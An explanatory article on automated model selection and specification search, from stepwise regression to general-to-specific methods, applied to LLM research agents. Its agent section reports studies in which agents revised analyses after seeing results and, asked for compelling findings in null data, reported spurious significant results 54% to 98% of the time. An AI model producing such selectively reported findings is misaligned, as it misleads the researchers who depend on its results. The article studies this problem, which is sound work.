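# Automated statistical model selection and the checking of empirical claims made by AI research agents

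## Why a result chosen by searching needs a different check

Automated statistical model selection uses a computer procedure to decide which statistical model to fit to a dataset and report. It dates from the 1960s, when stepwise regression programs began adding variables to an equation and dropping them according to fixed numerical rules. Econometricians later built programs that start from a large model and prune it, and computer scientists built AutoML, software that tries many learning algorithms and keeps the one with the best score. Since about 2025, researchers have also left the choice to research agents, which are systems built on large language models (LLMs) that read a dataset, write and run the analysis code, and report a finding. The usual measures of statistical uncertainty assume that somebody chose the analysis before seeing the data. All these methods violate that assumption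 because they use the data to choose the model.

### The basic quantities

Take a question that governments often pay to answer: does a training programme for people out of work raise employment? Suppose 2,000 people apply and a lottery gives half of them a place. A year later 55% of the programme group have jobs, against 50% of the others. An analyst would usually put this into a regression, an equation that relates an outcome to other variables:

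employed = a + b × programme + c × (age, education and other controls) + error

The coefficient b is the difference in employment between people in the programme and people outside it who have the same values of the controls. With a lottery and no controls, b is the gap between the two groups' employment rates, here 5 percentage points.

A different draw of 2,000 people would have given a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. For groups of 1,000 with about half of them employed, it is roughly 2.2 points.

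The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true, which here means that the programme does nothing. A gap of five points is about 2.24 standard errors from zero, so the p-value is about 0.025. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. If the programme does nothing, a sound test will still give a significant result in 5% of studies. This 5% is the test's nominal error rate, meaning its stated false-positive rate.

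A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which here is 0.6 to 9.4 points. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports a simulation of an employment-support trial of this size, with 2,000 people, half of them in the programme. In a simulation, researchers write the process that generates the data, so they know the true effect. Here they set it at 6.2 points to give a test named in advance 80% power, and that test found the effect in 78.8% of the simulated datasets. Such a trial therefore misses a real effect of that size about one time in five. An analyst who gets p = 0.12 on the first attempt has good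 reason to suspect that the effect is real and to try again with a different outcome.

### What the 5% assumes

The promise of a 5% error rate concerns one fixed analysis. Draw fresh data many times, run the same test each time, and count the false alarms. In the notation of Gunsilius and colleagues, an analysis q that somebody fixed in advance has a valid p-value if

Pr(p_q(D) ≤ α) ≤ α

whenever q's null hypothesis is true, where D is the data and α is the chosen threshold, such as 0.05. Now let the data influence which analysis gets reported, and call the chosen one Q. The relevant quantity becomes Pr(p_q(D) ≤ α | Q = q), the false-positive rate among the datasets on which the analyst ends up reporting q. Nothing in the original guarantee keeps that below α.

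An analyst can usually choose among many specifications. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices: outcome, sample, control variables, model and method of inference. The simulated trial records nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, each at 6 and 12 months, so there are 18 to choose from. Different subgroups and lists of controls add more possible specifications.

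The simplest case to work through is 20 independent tests, each of a null hypothesis that is true, each at the 5% level. One test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. All 20 avoid one with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

When no real effect exists, the chance of at least one false positive among independent tests at the 5% level is 9.75% with two tests, 23% with five, and above 99% with a hundred. An analyst who runs 20 such tests and reports the best one as if it were the only one has an actual error rate of 64%, although the nominal rate is 5%.

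Real specifications are rarely independent. For example, employment and earnings at 12 months rise and fall together, so tests on them tend to produce false positives together. The chance of at least one false positive is then usually lower than the formula gives, but a reader can't work out how much lower without knowing what the analyst tried. The expected number of false positives in 20 tests is still one, however closely the tests are related.

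### Leamer's complaint and the garden of forking paths

Specification search means trying several specifications on the same data and reporting one or a few of them. Readers generally don't know how many were tried, and the standard error printed under a coefficient looks the same whether the regression was the first or the thousandth. The economist Edward Leamer wrote a book on the practice, *Specification Searches* (1978). In the preface he recalled a university building where professors taught econometric theory on the top floor and broke their own rules when they fitted models in the basement. In *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983), he wrote more bluntly that economists fit huge numbers of models and publish the few they like.

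Leamer thought researchers would have to keep searching, since economic theory seldom settles which controls belong in an equation. He wanted them to show how much the estimate changes when the list of controls changes. Using data on executions and murders, he worked out the range of estimates that each of five imaginary readers could reach, given their different beliefs about which variables mattered. For four of the five, the range included both executions deterring murder and executions increasing it.

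The term p-hacking came later to describe specification search that favours statistically significant results, whether or not it is deliberate. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014) that the problem can arise even when someone runs only one regression, although the term suggests running many. They called this a garden of forking paths.

In the training programme example, suppose the analyst first tabulates employment by sex and sees a gap of 8 points among women and 2 points among men. An effect on women makes sense because the programme offered childcare, so the analyst runs a single regression, on the 1,000 women, and gets a p-value of about 0.01. But if the men had shown the larger gap, the analyst might have remembered that the course taught building skills and run the regression on them instead. If the programme in fact does nothing, there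 are as many men as women, and the analyst always tests the group with the larger gap, the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Someone who runs both tests and keeps the result with the lower p-value has the same false-positive rate, even though this analyst runs only one test and can truthfully say so.

This argument doesn't apply if the analyst would have chosen the same analysis whatever the data showed. In that case, looking at the data does not invalidate the p-value. The problem arises when the choice of analysis depends on the result, so that different data would have led the analyst to choose differently. A human researcher can't reliably say what they would have done with different data. Acting in good faith doesn't rule out the problem either. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that, for agents, revising an analysis after seeing results is enough to create this dependence,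 even without any wish for a favourable answer.

### Three ways for a claim to fail

A selected result is only one kind of bad result, and a safeguard against selection may do nothing about the others. An empirical claim can fail because:

- **The analyst chose the analysis for its result.** The regression on women is competent and the code is correct, but the p-value overstates the evidence.
- **The model is wrong for the question.** Suppose there was no lottery and people signed up themselves. Volunteers are probably more eager to work than non-volunteers, so b would measure eagerness along with training. An analyst could fix this regression in advance, run it once, report it honestly, and still be wrong about the programme.
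- **The analyst did not carry out the analysis as described.** The report states that people who skipped the follow-up survey were left out, while the code counts them as jobless. If more people skipped it in the comparison group, the error alone creates an apparent benefit.

Execution errors in agents' work can be hard to see. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots on econometric programming. Agents removed almost all the loud failures, in which a script crashes or leaves out results, but only about half the silent ones, in which the script runs and returns a wrong value. Most of the remaining errors were therefore silent.

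A competent referee can often spot an unsuitable model by reading the paper, and can find a mismatch between the code and the text by rerunning the code. Selecting a result from many analyses leaves much less evidence. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) points out that the analysis in an agent's report may use standard methods, sensible controls and reproducible code, and still be unusual among the defensible analyses.

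### Prediction and explanation

How much harm a search does also depends on what the model is for. An employment office that wants to predict which applicants will still be jobless in a year can search through thousands of models, provided that it scores the winner on a holdout, a set of people whose data the search did not use. The office knows which of those people found work, so it can count how often the model was right.

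A ministry deciding whether to fund the programme needs an explanation, in this case an estimate of b, the effect of the training. No dataset records that effect, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the training, so the estimate can't be checked against a true value. Fresh data can show whether the coefficient replicates, which is a useful check on model selection, but a coefficient that reflects the eagerness of volunteers rather than the training will also replicate.

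The two aims can conflict. Adding hours worked at month 6 to the equation will improve a forecast of employment at month 12, so software that selects for predictive accuracy would keep that variable. But if the programme works by getting people into jobs within six months, the variable absorbs much of the effect and b shrinks towards zero.

### What a research agent does, and who uses one

An LLM by itself only produces text. An agent adds a program that runs the commands the LLM writes, returns the output to it, and repeats this until the LLM gives a final answer. The researcher puts the data and a codebook in a folder and types a request, which may name the exact estimator or just ask for something interesting. The agent opens the files, computes summaries, fits some statistical models, compares them, revises its code and writes a report.

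Gunsilius and colleagues logged nearly 3,000 such sessions, in which OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna analysed data from a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs. Inspecting data took up 85% of the steps in the first tenth of a session. Of the agents, 97.9% ran some analysis before writing any script file, and about 23.5% edited the script holding their final analysis after they had begun the report. The request had asked for the most statistically compelling finding, which invites exploration, so a narrower request might produce less of it. Still, the agents generally explored the data before settling on an analysis, and the usual interpretation of a p-value requires the analysis to be planned first.

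Searching has also become very cheap. Miao and colleagues had each of their agents fit 100 models and choose one to report, and a session took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Human teams given the same data already reach different answers, and agents also tend strongly to report significant results when the request encourages it. Gunsilius and colleagues asked four agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no effects, and the agents reported a significant one between 54% and 98% of the time.

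Many researchers now work this way, though estimates vary with who is surveyed. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, conducted in February and March 2026, in which 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. Anthropic had recruited the respondents for a study that offered access to its own product, so the sample probably overrepresents people who are curious about coding agents. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* (Yang, 2026) covers all the sciences but only that one tool, and reports a much lower share. About 2.1% of scientists with GitHub profiles linked to a researcher ID used it in February.

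Use has grown quickly since. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found that by October, 40% of the social scientists it surveyed were regular users. The study also randomly selected 400 researchers to receive free access to an agent. They became more likely than a control group to use AI for analysis (42% against 35%) and for robustness checks (39% against 28%). They also started 14% more empirical projects, but had not submitted or posted more papers after six months. A robustness check is one more specification. It can reassure readers if the paper reports every specification tried; otherwise, it can give the author another result to choose from.

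The figures for scientists in general cover all kinds of AI, including agents. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the 637 scientists surveyed used AI every day. The respondents came from online panels, and Hall cautions in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that these may overrepresent frequent users. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output.

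Checking an agent's output can catch a wrong number or a poor model, but it reveals little about which other analyses the agent would have reported if the data had been different. Statisticians designed their safeguards against this problem for searches they could describe. A stepwise program follows a written rule, a correction for multiple tests needs a list of the tests, and a holdout works only while the search doesn't use the held-out data. An agent with an open-ended request has no written rule and no list of tests. However, it leaves a log, and a researcher can erase the agent's memory and run it again, which nobody could do with the economists Leamer wrote about. Which of the old safeguards still work on an agent's search?

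## Stepwise regression and the case against it

Stepwise regression is a procedure for choosing which explanatory variables, or predictors, to include in a regression equation. Suppose the employment office has recorded 20 facts about each applicant, such as age, schooling, past earnings and distance from the nearest town, and wants an equation to predict employment a year later. Each fact can be included or left out, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible equations.

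### How the procedures work

Forward selection starts with no predictors. The program fits 20 regressions with one predictor each and adds the predictor with the smallest p-value, provided that this is below a threshold the user has set. It then tries each of the other 19 alongside the first, adds the best of them, and goes on until no remaining candidate passes the threshold. The test at each step compares the equation with and without the candidate:

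F = (RSS_without − RSS_with) / (RSS_with / (n − p))

The residual sum of squares (RSS) is the sum of the squared differences between the actual outcomes and the equation's predictions. There are n people, and the larger equation, which includes the candidate variable, has p coefficients. A large F means that the candidate reduces the error by more than a useless variable usually would. NCSS's *Stepwise Regression* describes, for users of one statistics package, a version in which a variable is never removed once added, even if later additions make it redundant.

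Backward elimination begins with all 20 predictors. The program removes the one with the largest p-value, refits the equation and repeats. Minitab's *Using stepwise regression and best subsets regression* explains that the program stops when every remaining predictor has a p-value at or below the threshold. Unlike forward selection, backward elimination requires more observations than predictors.

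The combined procedure, which many people mean by "stepwise", works forwards but retests every variable in the equation after each addition and removes any that no longer pass. It stops when no variable can enter or leave. The default p-value threshold in SAS is 0.15 for both entry and removal. Some programs instead minimise Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which is n log(RSS/n) + 2p. In a large sample, adding one variable lowers the AIC whenever its p-value is below about 0.16, so the two methods often give much the same result.

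M. A. Efroymson published the combined algorithm in 1960, and the software packages that universities began to share that decade soon included it. Computing time was expensive, and forward selection among 20 candidates needs at most 210 regressions, compared with more than a million for a full search. The statisticians Cook and Weisberg, quoted in the University of Texas' *COMMON MISTEAKS*, called stepwise procedures "easy to explain, inexpensive to compute, and widely used", but advised against automatic stopping rules, which can discard reasonable equations.

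The 0.15 threshold lets false positives through more often than a user might expect. If all 20 candidates are independent noise, the chance that at least one passes on the first step is 1 − 0.85^20, or 96%.

### Freedman's experiment with pure noise

In *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983), the Berkeley statistician David Freedman showed how misleading the final equation can be. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, so that no column was related to any other, and treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as predictors. He regressed the outcome on all 50, kept those with p-values below 0.25, and ran a second regression on the same data using only the predictors he had kept.

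*Regression estimators of causal effects*, a set of teaching notes from OSE Data Science, includes the full output of one rerun. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the equation accounts for, and adjusted R² is meant to correct R² for the number of predictors.

| | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | 50 | 19 |
| R² | 0.545 | 0.402 |
| Adjusted R² | 0.081 | 0.260 |
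| Coefficients with p below 0.05 | 3 | 6 |
| p-value for the equation as a whole | 0.286 | 0.0006 |

The first-pass R² is high only because there are so many predictors. With pure noise, its expected value is the number of predictors divided by n − 1, here 50/99, and the test of the whole equation accounts for this. After the screening, however, an equation fitted to random numbers appears to show a real relationship.

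Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, repeated the experiment 1,000 times, compared with Freedman's ten, and the effect held up. The average p-value for the whole equation fell from 0.50 in the first pass to 0.011 in the second. R² in the second pass averaged 0.31, while another thousand repetitions in Ding's *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) centred on about 0.37. Both figures are far above the 0.13 expected from 12 or 13 noise predictors picked in advance, and about that many should survive the screening.

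The second regression keeps only the predictors that happened to correlate with the outcome in this sample, and its formulas account for 19 predictors although the analyst tried 50. As a result, the estimated error variance and the standard errors are too small. In the rerun, one predictor's p-value fell from 0.175 to 0.008 without any new data.

Real stepwise programs underestimate the error variance too. In *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992) conclude that this starts to matter in practice at about one candidate variable for every four observations. (This is not the Freedman mentioned earlier.) For the University of Wisconsin's *Example* (2015), Frees ran a stepwise program on data of the same size as the Berkeley experiment. With a loose threshold, the program kept six noise variables, and the resulting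 equation had an R² of 22.9% and an overall p-value below 0.001.

An employment office with 2,000 applicants and 20 candidate predictors is far from that ratio. Its model's R² would be too high by only about one percentage point, and the estimated error variance would be nearly right. But a bigger sample does not stop the program from keeping predictors that correlate with the outcome by chance.

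### Lovell's correction

The economist Michael Lovell wrote about the same problem in *Data Mining* (1983). Spanos (2000) quotes his complaint that stepwise programs had partly automated "fishing over alternative models" without a matching gain in knowledge of the economy. Lovell generated candidate predictors unrelated to the outcome, kept the two that looked strongest, and proposed a rule of thumb for correcting the result. Reed College uses the experiment to teach econometrics.

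By the same arithmetic as for 20 independent tests, an analyst who tries c independent noise candidates and keeps the best one has a chance of 1 − (1 − a)^c that the winner is significant at level a. Now let the analyst keep the best k. Imagine dividing the candidates into k equal groups and taking the winner of each. Every winner has beaten a field of c/k, so the actual significance level of each is about

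1 − (1 − a)^(c/k).

Suppose an analyst tries 20 background variables, keeps two and reports both as significant at 5%. Each is the best of ten, so the actual significance level is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. To bring it down to 5%, the analyst would have to require a p-value below about 0.005.

This rule is only an approximation, because the best two of 20 may both come from the same group and real candidates are seldom independent. It also does not account for the shrunken standard errors in Freedman's second pass. With 50 candidates and 19 survivors, the rule gives an actual level of 13%, but six of the 19 coefficients (32%) were significant in the rerun. A more serious limitation is that a reader must know c, which published regression tables seldom include.

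Lovell also tested searches that had something to find. He took 20 macroeconomic series, generated artificial outcomes from a few of them, and tried three rules for recovering the right ones. The first was stepwise regression, the second took the equation with the highest adjusted R², and the third took the equation whose weakest coefficient was the most significant. None was dependable. Macroeconomic series tend to rise and fall together, so a wrong variable can easily stand in for a right one. (Econometricians later reused his database to argue that a better-designed search could do well.)

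### What else goes wrong

Pure noise is an extreme case, since most researchers have at least a few predictors that matter. Derksen and Keselman (1992) simulated forward, backward and stepwise selection with a mixture of real and noise predictors. With more candidate predictors, more noise variables entered the final equation. Correlation among the predictors affected how often the real ones were selected, while sample size had little practical effect on how many were.

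They did find that they could estimate the true explanatory power by adjusting R² for all the candidate variables instead of only the ones selected. Applied to the second pass of the Freedman rerun, this adjustment turns 0.402 into 1 − (99/49) × 0.598, or about −0.21. A negative value means no sign of explanatory power, which is correct.

The biostatistician Frank Harrell later listed the faults of stepwise regression, and statistics teachers still circulate his list. The coefficients are too large, the standard errors are too small, the p-values no longer have their stated meaning, and the choice of variables is unstable.

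Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, measured how much stepwise selection exaggerates a weak but real effect. They simulated datasets of 40 observations and eight predictors, one of which had a true coefficient of 0.05. When stepwise selection kept that predictor, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168. The standard error in such a sample is about 0.16, so an estimate has to be larger than about 0.23, in either direction, to pass the 0.15 significance threshold, which rules out an accurate estimate of 0.05.

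Stepwise selection also makes confidence intervals unreliable. The same researchers ran SAS's stepwise procedure on 10,000 datasets with 20 noise predictors and found that only 41.9% of the 95% intervals for the variables it kept contained the true value, zero. They note that with a threshold of 0.05 the figure would be exactly 0%, because a noise variable would then stay in the model only if its interval excluded zero.

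Instability comes mostly from correlated predictors. If past earnings and past months in work carry nearly the same information, replacing a handful of applicants in the sample can change which one the program keeps, and the report will then present that one as important and leave the other out. Even rewriting the variables can change the result. An equation with last year's earnings and the previous year's earnings makes exactly the same predictions as one with last year's earnings and the change between the two years. But if the program drops one variable from each version, the two equations may no longer be equivalent. Smith (2018) regards this sensitivity to inconsequential changes as a fatal problem.

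Replacing stepwise regression with another automatic search doesn't help much. SAS's *Model Selection Issues* warns that many of the same faults affect programs that compare all subsets of the predictors, and Lukacs and colleagues blame the practice of choosing one best model and drawing conclusions from it alone.

### Why people still use it

Researchers kept using stepwise regression despite the criticism. Surveys that Smith collected found stepwise selection in 57% of the 2004 papers that reported multiple regressions in three leading ecology and behaviour journals, and in 20% of the 2008 articles in four leading epidemiology journals. In two Chinese epidemiology journals, 44% of the articles from 2004 to 2008 that used multiple regression used stepwise selection. These counts are old, and current use could be quite different. They also leave out informal stepwise selection. Reed College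 tells its students that many econometricians do this, adding and dropping variables by hand.

There is a reasonable case for selecting predictors when the aim is prediction. Every extra predictor improves the fit to the original data, but a useless one makes predictions for new people slightly worse because its coefficient is only estimation error. Ding simulated 200 observations with 40 predictors, of which ten mattered, and added them one at a time. Error in the original data kept falling, while error in a second dataset fell until the ten real predictors were in and then rose. But Ding added the real predictors first, whereas a selection program has to identify them from the data. Smith argues that stepwise regression gets worse at this as the number of candidates grows, which is also when people most want to use it.

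A short model is also practical. A caseworker can ask an applicant five questions but not fifty, and if the five-question model forecasts well on held-out data, it hardly matters that another five questions might have done equally well.

### Shrinkage, the lasso and model averaging

Stepwise selection gives a variable either its full estimated coefficient or zero. Shrinkage methods pull coefficients towards zero by degrees instead. Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard introduced in 1970, picks the coefficients b that minimise

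RSS + λ × (sum of b²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani published in 1996, penalises the sum of the absolute values |b|, and this small change makes some coefficients exactly zero. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation: they split the data into, say, ten parts, fit the equation on nine, measure its error on the tenth, and rotate.

If two uncorrelated, suitably scaled predictors have ordinary least-squares estimates of 0.12 and 0.08, a yes-or-no rule with a cutoff of 0.10 returns 0.12 and 0, so a small difference in the data has a large effect. Ridge with λ = 0.25 divides both estimates by 1.25, giving 0.096 and 0.064. The lasso with λ = 0.2 subtracts 0.10 from each and stops at zero, giving 0.02 and 0. It still drops the weaker predictor, but a predictor just above the cutoff gets a coefficient close to zero.

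Model averaging keeps many equations and weights them by how well they fit. Lukacs and colleagues tested a version in which each equation's weight is proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between its AIC (they used a small-sample variant) and the lowest AIC. With two equations and a gap of 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the better equation gives schooling a coefficient of 0.20 and the other leaves it out, the average is 0.73 × 0.20, or about 0.15.

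On the noise data, the averaged intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the stepwise intervals. For the weak effect of 0.05, the averaged estimate was 0.031, which is too low but much closer than the stepwise estimate of 0.168. Two of the three researchers had written the standard book on model averaging, and their test favoured averaging because the predictors were independent. When predictors are correlated, the meaning of the coefficient on schooling depends on whether the equation includes past earnings, so it is unclear what an average across both equations measures.

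Shrinkage methods such as the lasso mostly improve prediction and leave much of the inference problem unsolved. They deliberately shrink coefficients toward zero, so the usual confidence intervals are centred in the wrong place. An analyst who uses the lasso to pick variables and then runs an ordinary regression on them with the same data is repeating Freedman's two-pass procedure with a better screening method. Valid p-values after such a search need formal corrections, which statisticians developed later.

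The lasso can also bias the estimate of a programme's effect. Suppose people sign up for the training themselves, and motivation strongly affects who joins but only modestly affects who finds work. The lasso may drop motivation as a weak predictor of employment, and the coefficient on the programme then includes the effect of motivation. Model averaging instead requires a list of equations to average over, which Lukacs and colleagues advise researchers to draw up from theory and past research before the analysis begins.

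## General-to-specific selection: the case that automated search can be disciplined

A group of econometricians associated with the London School of Economics (LSE) were more hopeful about automated selection. They blamed the failures of stepwise regression on how the programs search, and thought a better search could do almost as well as an analyst who already knew which variables belonged in the equation. Their method, general-to-specific selection, starts with a large model that passes a set of diagnostic tests and removes variables as long as the model still passes them. David Hendry did the most to develop the method, and he and his colleagues implemented it in two programs, PcGets and later Autometrics.

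### Why start with the large model

*A Brief History of General-to-specific Modelling* (Hendry, 2024) traces the idea to the econometrician Denis Sargan, who later taught at the LSE. In 1957 Sargan warned that economic theory was too abstract for the data, so published regressions left out important variables. Few economists agreed at the time. Keynes and Koopmans had attacked research that did anything more than estimate an equation taken from theory. But in 1962 the statistician T. W. Anderson showed that when a researcher has to choose how many powers of a variable to include, working down from a high number is better than working up from a low one. He later showed the same for choosing the number of past periods, or lags. In 1978 Hendry and three colleagues published a model of British consumer spending that they had built and tested by hand along these lines, and other researchers copied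 their approach.

One reason to start with a large model is that some variables show their full effect only when they are included together. Suppose an applicant's chance of finding work depends on how much their earnings changed between the two years before the programme. The equation then needs both years' earnings, with opposite signs. If the two have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, a regression on either year alone shows only a tenth of its effect. Forward selection tries one variable at a time and may add neither, while a program that starts with both can estimate the full effect. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2010) say in *Evaluating Automatic Model Selection* that pairs like this can cause trouble for both stepwise searches and the lasso.

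Another reason is that a researcher can't tell from a failed diagnostic test alone what to fix. Campos, Ericsson and Hendry (2005), in *General-to-specific Modeling*, give the example of a coefficient that changes partway through the sample. A missing variable could cause this, but so could several other faults, and a researcher building up from a small model has to guess which one to repair.

### How the algorithm works

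The data-generating process is the mechanism that produced the data. For an economy it involves millions of variables, so Hendry's school tries to model only the local data-generating process, the joint probability distribution of the variables the researcher has chosen to study. The general model is supposed to contain this distribution as a special case.

Krolzig and Hendry (2000), in *Computer Automation of General-to-Specific Model Selection Procedures*, describe the steps in PcGets:

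1. The researcher writes down a general model containing every variable and lag that might matter.
2. The program fits this model and runs diagnostic tests on the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes. In their experiments there were five tests. Two check whether the equation still predicts well in the second half of the sample and in the last tenth. The others check whether the residuals follow a normal distribution, whether they are unrelated to earlier residuals, and whether their spread is constant.
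3. As an optional first filter, the program tests the weakest variables in blocks, at a loose threshold such as 10%, and removes the blocks that add nothing detectable.
4. The program starts a separate deletion path from each insignificant variable. On each path it removes the weakest variable, refits the equation and repeats the diagnostic tests. If a test fails, it restores the variable and tries the next weakest. The path ends when the program can't remove anything else.
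5. Different paths can end at different models. The program pools the variables from all of them and discards any model that fits significantly worse than the pooled one. Econometricians call this an encompassing test. If several models survive, the program pools their variables and searches again from there, and if that doesn't settle the matter, it uses a criterion such as the AIC to choose.
6. The program can then retest each surviving variable in two overlapping parts of the sample. A variable that is significant overall and in both parts gets a reliability score of 100%, which falls to 75% if it is significant in only one part and 50% if in neither.

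The separate paths are meant to counter the instability of stepwise selection. When two variables are near-duplicates, a program that follows only one path may drop the wrong one early and then keep several other variables as stand-ins for it. With many paths, some will probably keep the right variable, and the encompassing test can show that the stand-ins are redundant. In simulations, Turner, an economist at Loughborough University, found that searching many paths worked better than searching one, especially when the data wandered over time without returning to a fixed average.

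Jurgen Doornik's Autometrics arranges the possible deletions as a tree and searches its branches. It accepts a deletion only if the smaller model still passes a test against the original general model, and it reports all the end models.

The program can also handle more candidate variables than observations, although no regression can include them all at once. Hendry (2011), in *Empirical Economic Model Discovery and Theory Evaluation*, explains that it alternates between adding variables in blocks and pruning them. This works only if fewer variables matter than there are observations.

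The main use of this ability is indicator saturation, which looks for outliers and sudden shifts. The researcher adds one variable for each observation, equal to 1 for that observation and 0 for all others, so 100 quarters of data need 100 extra variables. In the simplest version, the program tests the first 50, records which are significant, does the same with the other 50, and then tests the recorded ones together. A single variable that is still significant marks an unusual quarter, and a run of them after 1973 might mark the oil crisis. At a 1% threshold, the program flags about one ordinary quarter in every 100 by chance.

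### Why 2^N models need not mean 2^N tests

With N candidate variables there are 2^N possible equations, and critics such as Leamer argued that searching through so many makes the final p-values meaningless. Hendry's school replies that the program chooses variables and doesn't have to compare all the models.

The argument is clearest when the candidate variables are orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated with one another in the sample. Removing one variable then leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The analyst can fit a single regression with all the variables, rank them by the size of their t-statistics (each coefficient divided by its standard error), and keep those above a cut-off. Castle and colleagues call this the 1-cut rule. With 1,000 candidates there are about 10^301 possible models, but the analyst runs only one regression and makes one decision.

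The number of irrelevant variables kept depends on the number of irrelevant candidates and the significance threshold. With 100 irrelevant candidates, a 1% threshold keeps one on average, and a 5% threshold keeps five. An analyst who wants to keep no more than one irrelevant variable on average can set the threshold at 1/N, where N is the number of candidate variables.

This answers the complaint about 2^N models, but there are still N comparisons with the cut-off. With 100 independent irrelevant candidates and a 1% threshold, the chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, about the same as the chance of a false positive in 20 independent tests at 5%. Castle and colleagues say that this overall figure is a poor measure of how well the selection worked, since the procedure still removed 99% of the irrelevant variables. That defence seems reasonable if the aim is a good equation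 for consumer spending, where one stray variable does little damage, but it is weaker if someone then reports the stray variable as a finding.

### What a strict threshold costs

A stricter threshold also removes more of the variables that matter. The relevant quantity is a variable's expected t-statistic, roughly its true coefficient divided by the standard error. The chance of keeping the variable, even when the analyst tests the correct equation and does no searching, is approximately:

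| Expected t | Kept at 5% | Kept at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 28% |
| 3 | 85% | 66% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% |

The planned test in the simulated employment trial had 80% power, which corresponds to an expected t of about 2.8. Testing at 1% would cut the power to about 59%. The losses multiply when several variables must all be found significant. Campos and colleagues point out that if an equation has three independent variables, each with an expected t of 2, an analyst who knows the equation and tests at 5% will find all three significant only about one time in eight. At 1%, it is about one time in 50.

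They call these losses costs of inference, because nobody can avoid them with the data available. They argue that critics confused these with costs of search, which are the additional errors that come from starting with a general model instead of the correct one. A program may fail to find the true equation in data where an analyst who began with that equation would also have dropped part of it.

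*The Properties of Automatic Gets Modelling* (Hendry and Krolzig, 2002) describes two preset strategies in PcGets that let the user choose how to balance the risk of omitting relevant variables against the risk of keeping irrelevant ones. The Liberal strategy gives the two risks roughly equal weight, and the Conservative strategy is stricter about which variables it keeps, especially in small samples.

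### Hoover and Perez return to Lovell's data

Hendry's school had mostly argued from principle until Hoover and Perez (1999), in *Data mining reconsidered*, wrote the procedure as a program and tested it. They ran the program on 1,000 simulated datasets for each of nine models, using data patterned after the macroeconomic series on which Lovell had found no search rule dependable. Each dataset covered about 35 years of quarters, according to Campos and colleagues. The true equations used very few of the general model's 40 candidate variables, which were 18 economic series, the previous quarter's value of each, and four lags of the outcome.

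At a 5% threshold, the program usually found the true equation plus about two irrelevant variables, or 5% of the roughly 40 candidates. Stricter thresholds removed most of the irrelevant variables and few relevant ones. By contrast, Lovell's rule of thumb gives an actual significance level of 64% for each of the best two of 40 noise candidates.

The two figures are consistent because the 5% is the share of irrelevant candidates that the program keeps, while the 64% is the chance that the best of 20 irrelevant candidates looks significant. A reader judging whether a particular variable in a published equation is relevant needs a measure closer to Lovell's.

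Hendry and Krolzig's *Improving on 'Data mining reconsidered' by K.D. Hoover and S.J. Perez* (1999), published in the same journal issue, reran some of the experiments with an early version of PcGets. Its main addition was an overall test of whether the 40 candidate variables together explained anything. If the test was not significant, the program stopped and reported an empty equation. With a 10% threshold, for example, only one in ten datasets with no real effects goes on to a full search, so even if that search keeps four variables, the average across all such datasets is 0.4. With a 1% threshold for the overall test, PcGets reported an empty equation in 97.2% of datasets with no real effects. Hendry later thought this setting too strict because it also made real effects harder to find.

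Bruce Hansen doubted that the elaborate algorithm was necessary. In *Discussion of 'Data Mining Reconsidered'* (1999), he reported that simple information criteria did at least as well. He used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which resembles the AIC but has a penalty of log(n) for each variable instead of 2.

In their 2002 paper, Hendry and Krolzig calculated how the BIC would perform with 140 observations and 40 irrelevant candidate variables. It keeps a variable if its t-statistic exceeds a threshold between 1.9 and 2.24, depending on how many others are in the equation. It would then correctly choose the empty equation between 9% and 30% of the time. Hansen had got 45% by first cutting the list to the ten strongest candidates, and 95% by also doubling the penalty. But the doubled penalty raises the threshold to about 3.1, so the rule would discard many relevant variables with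 an expected t-statistic of 2 or 3.

That loss didn't show up in Hansen's results because the real effects in these experiments were either very large or very small. The experiments were therefore an easy test for Hoover and Perez's program too.

### A harder test, with known effects

Krolzig and Hendry's experiment included the difficult middle range. Five variables affected the outcome, with expected t-statistics of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The general model had 22 terms, 17 of them irrelevant. They generated 1,000 datasets of 100 observations and compared PcGets with an analyst who knew the correct equation and tested only its five variables. The table gives the percentage of datasets in which each kind of variable stayed in the model.

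| Expected t | PcGets at 5% | Correct equation at 5% | PcGets at 1% | Correct equation at 1% | PcGets at 1%, with first filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (irrelevant) | 6.9 | – | 1.9 | – | 0.9 |
| 2 | 49.3 | 47.3 | 28.2 | 25.8 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 42.8 |
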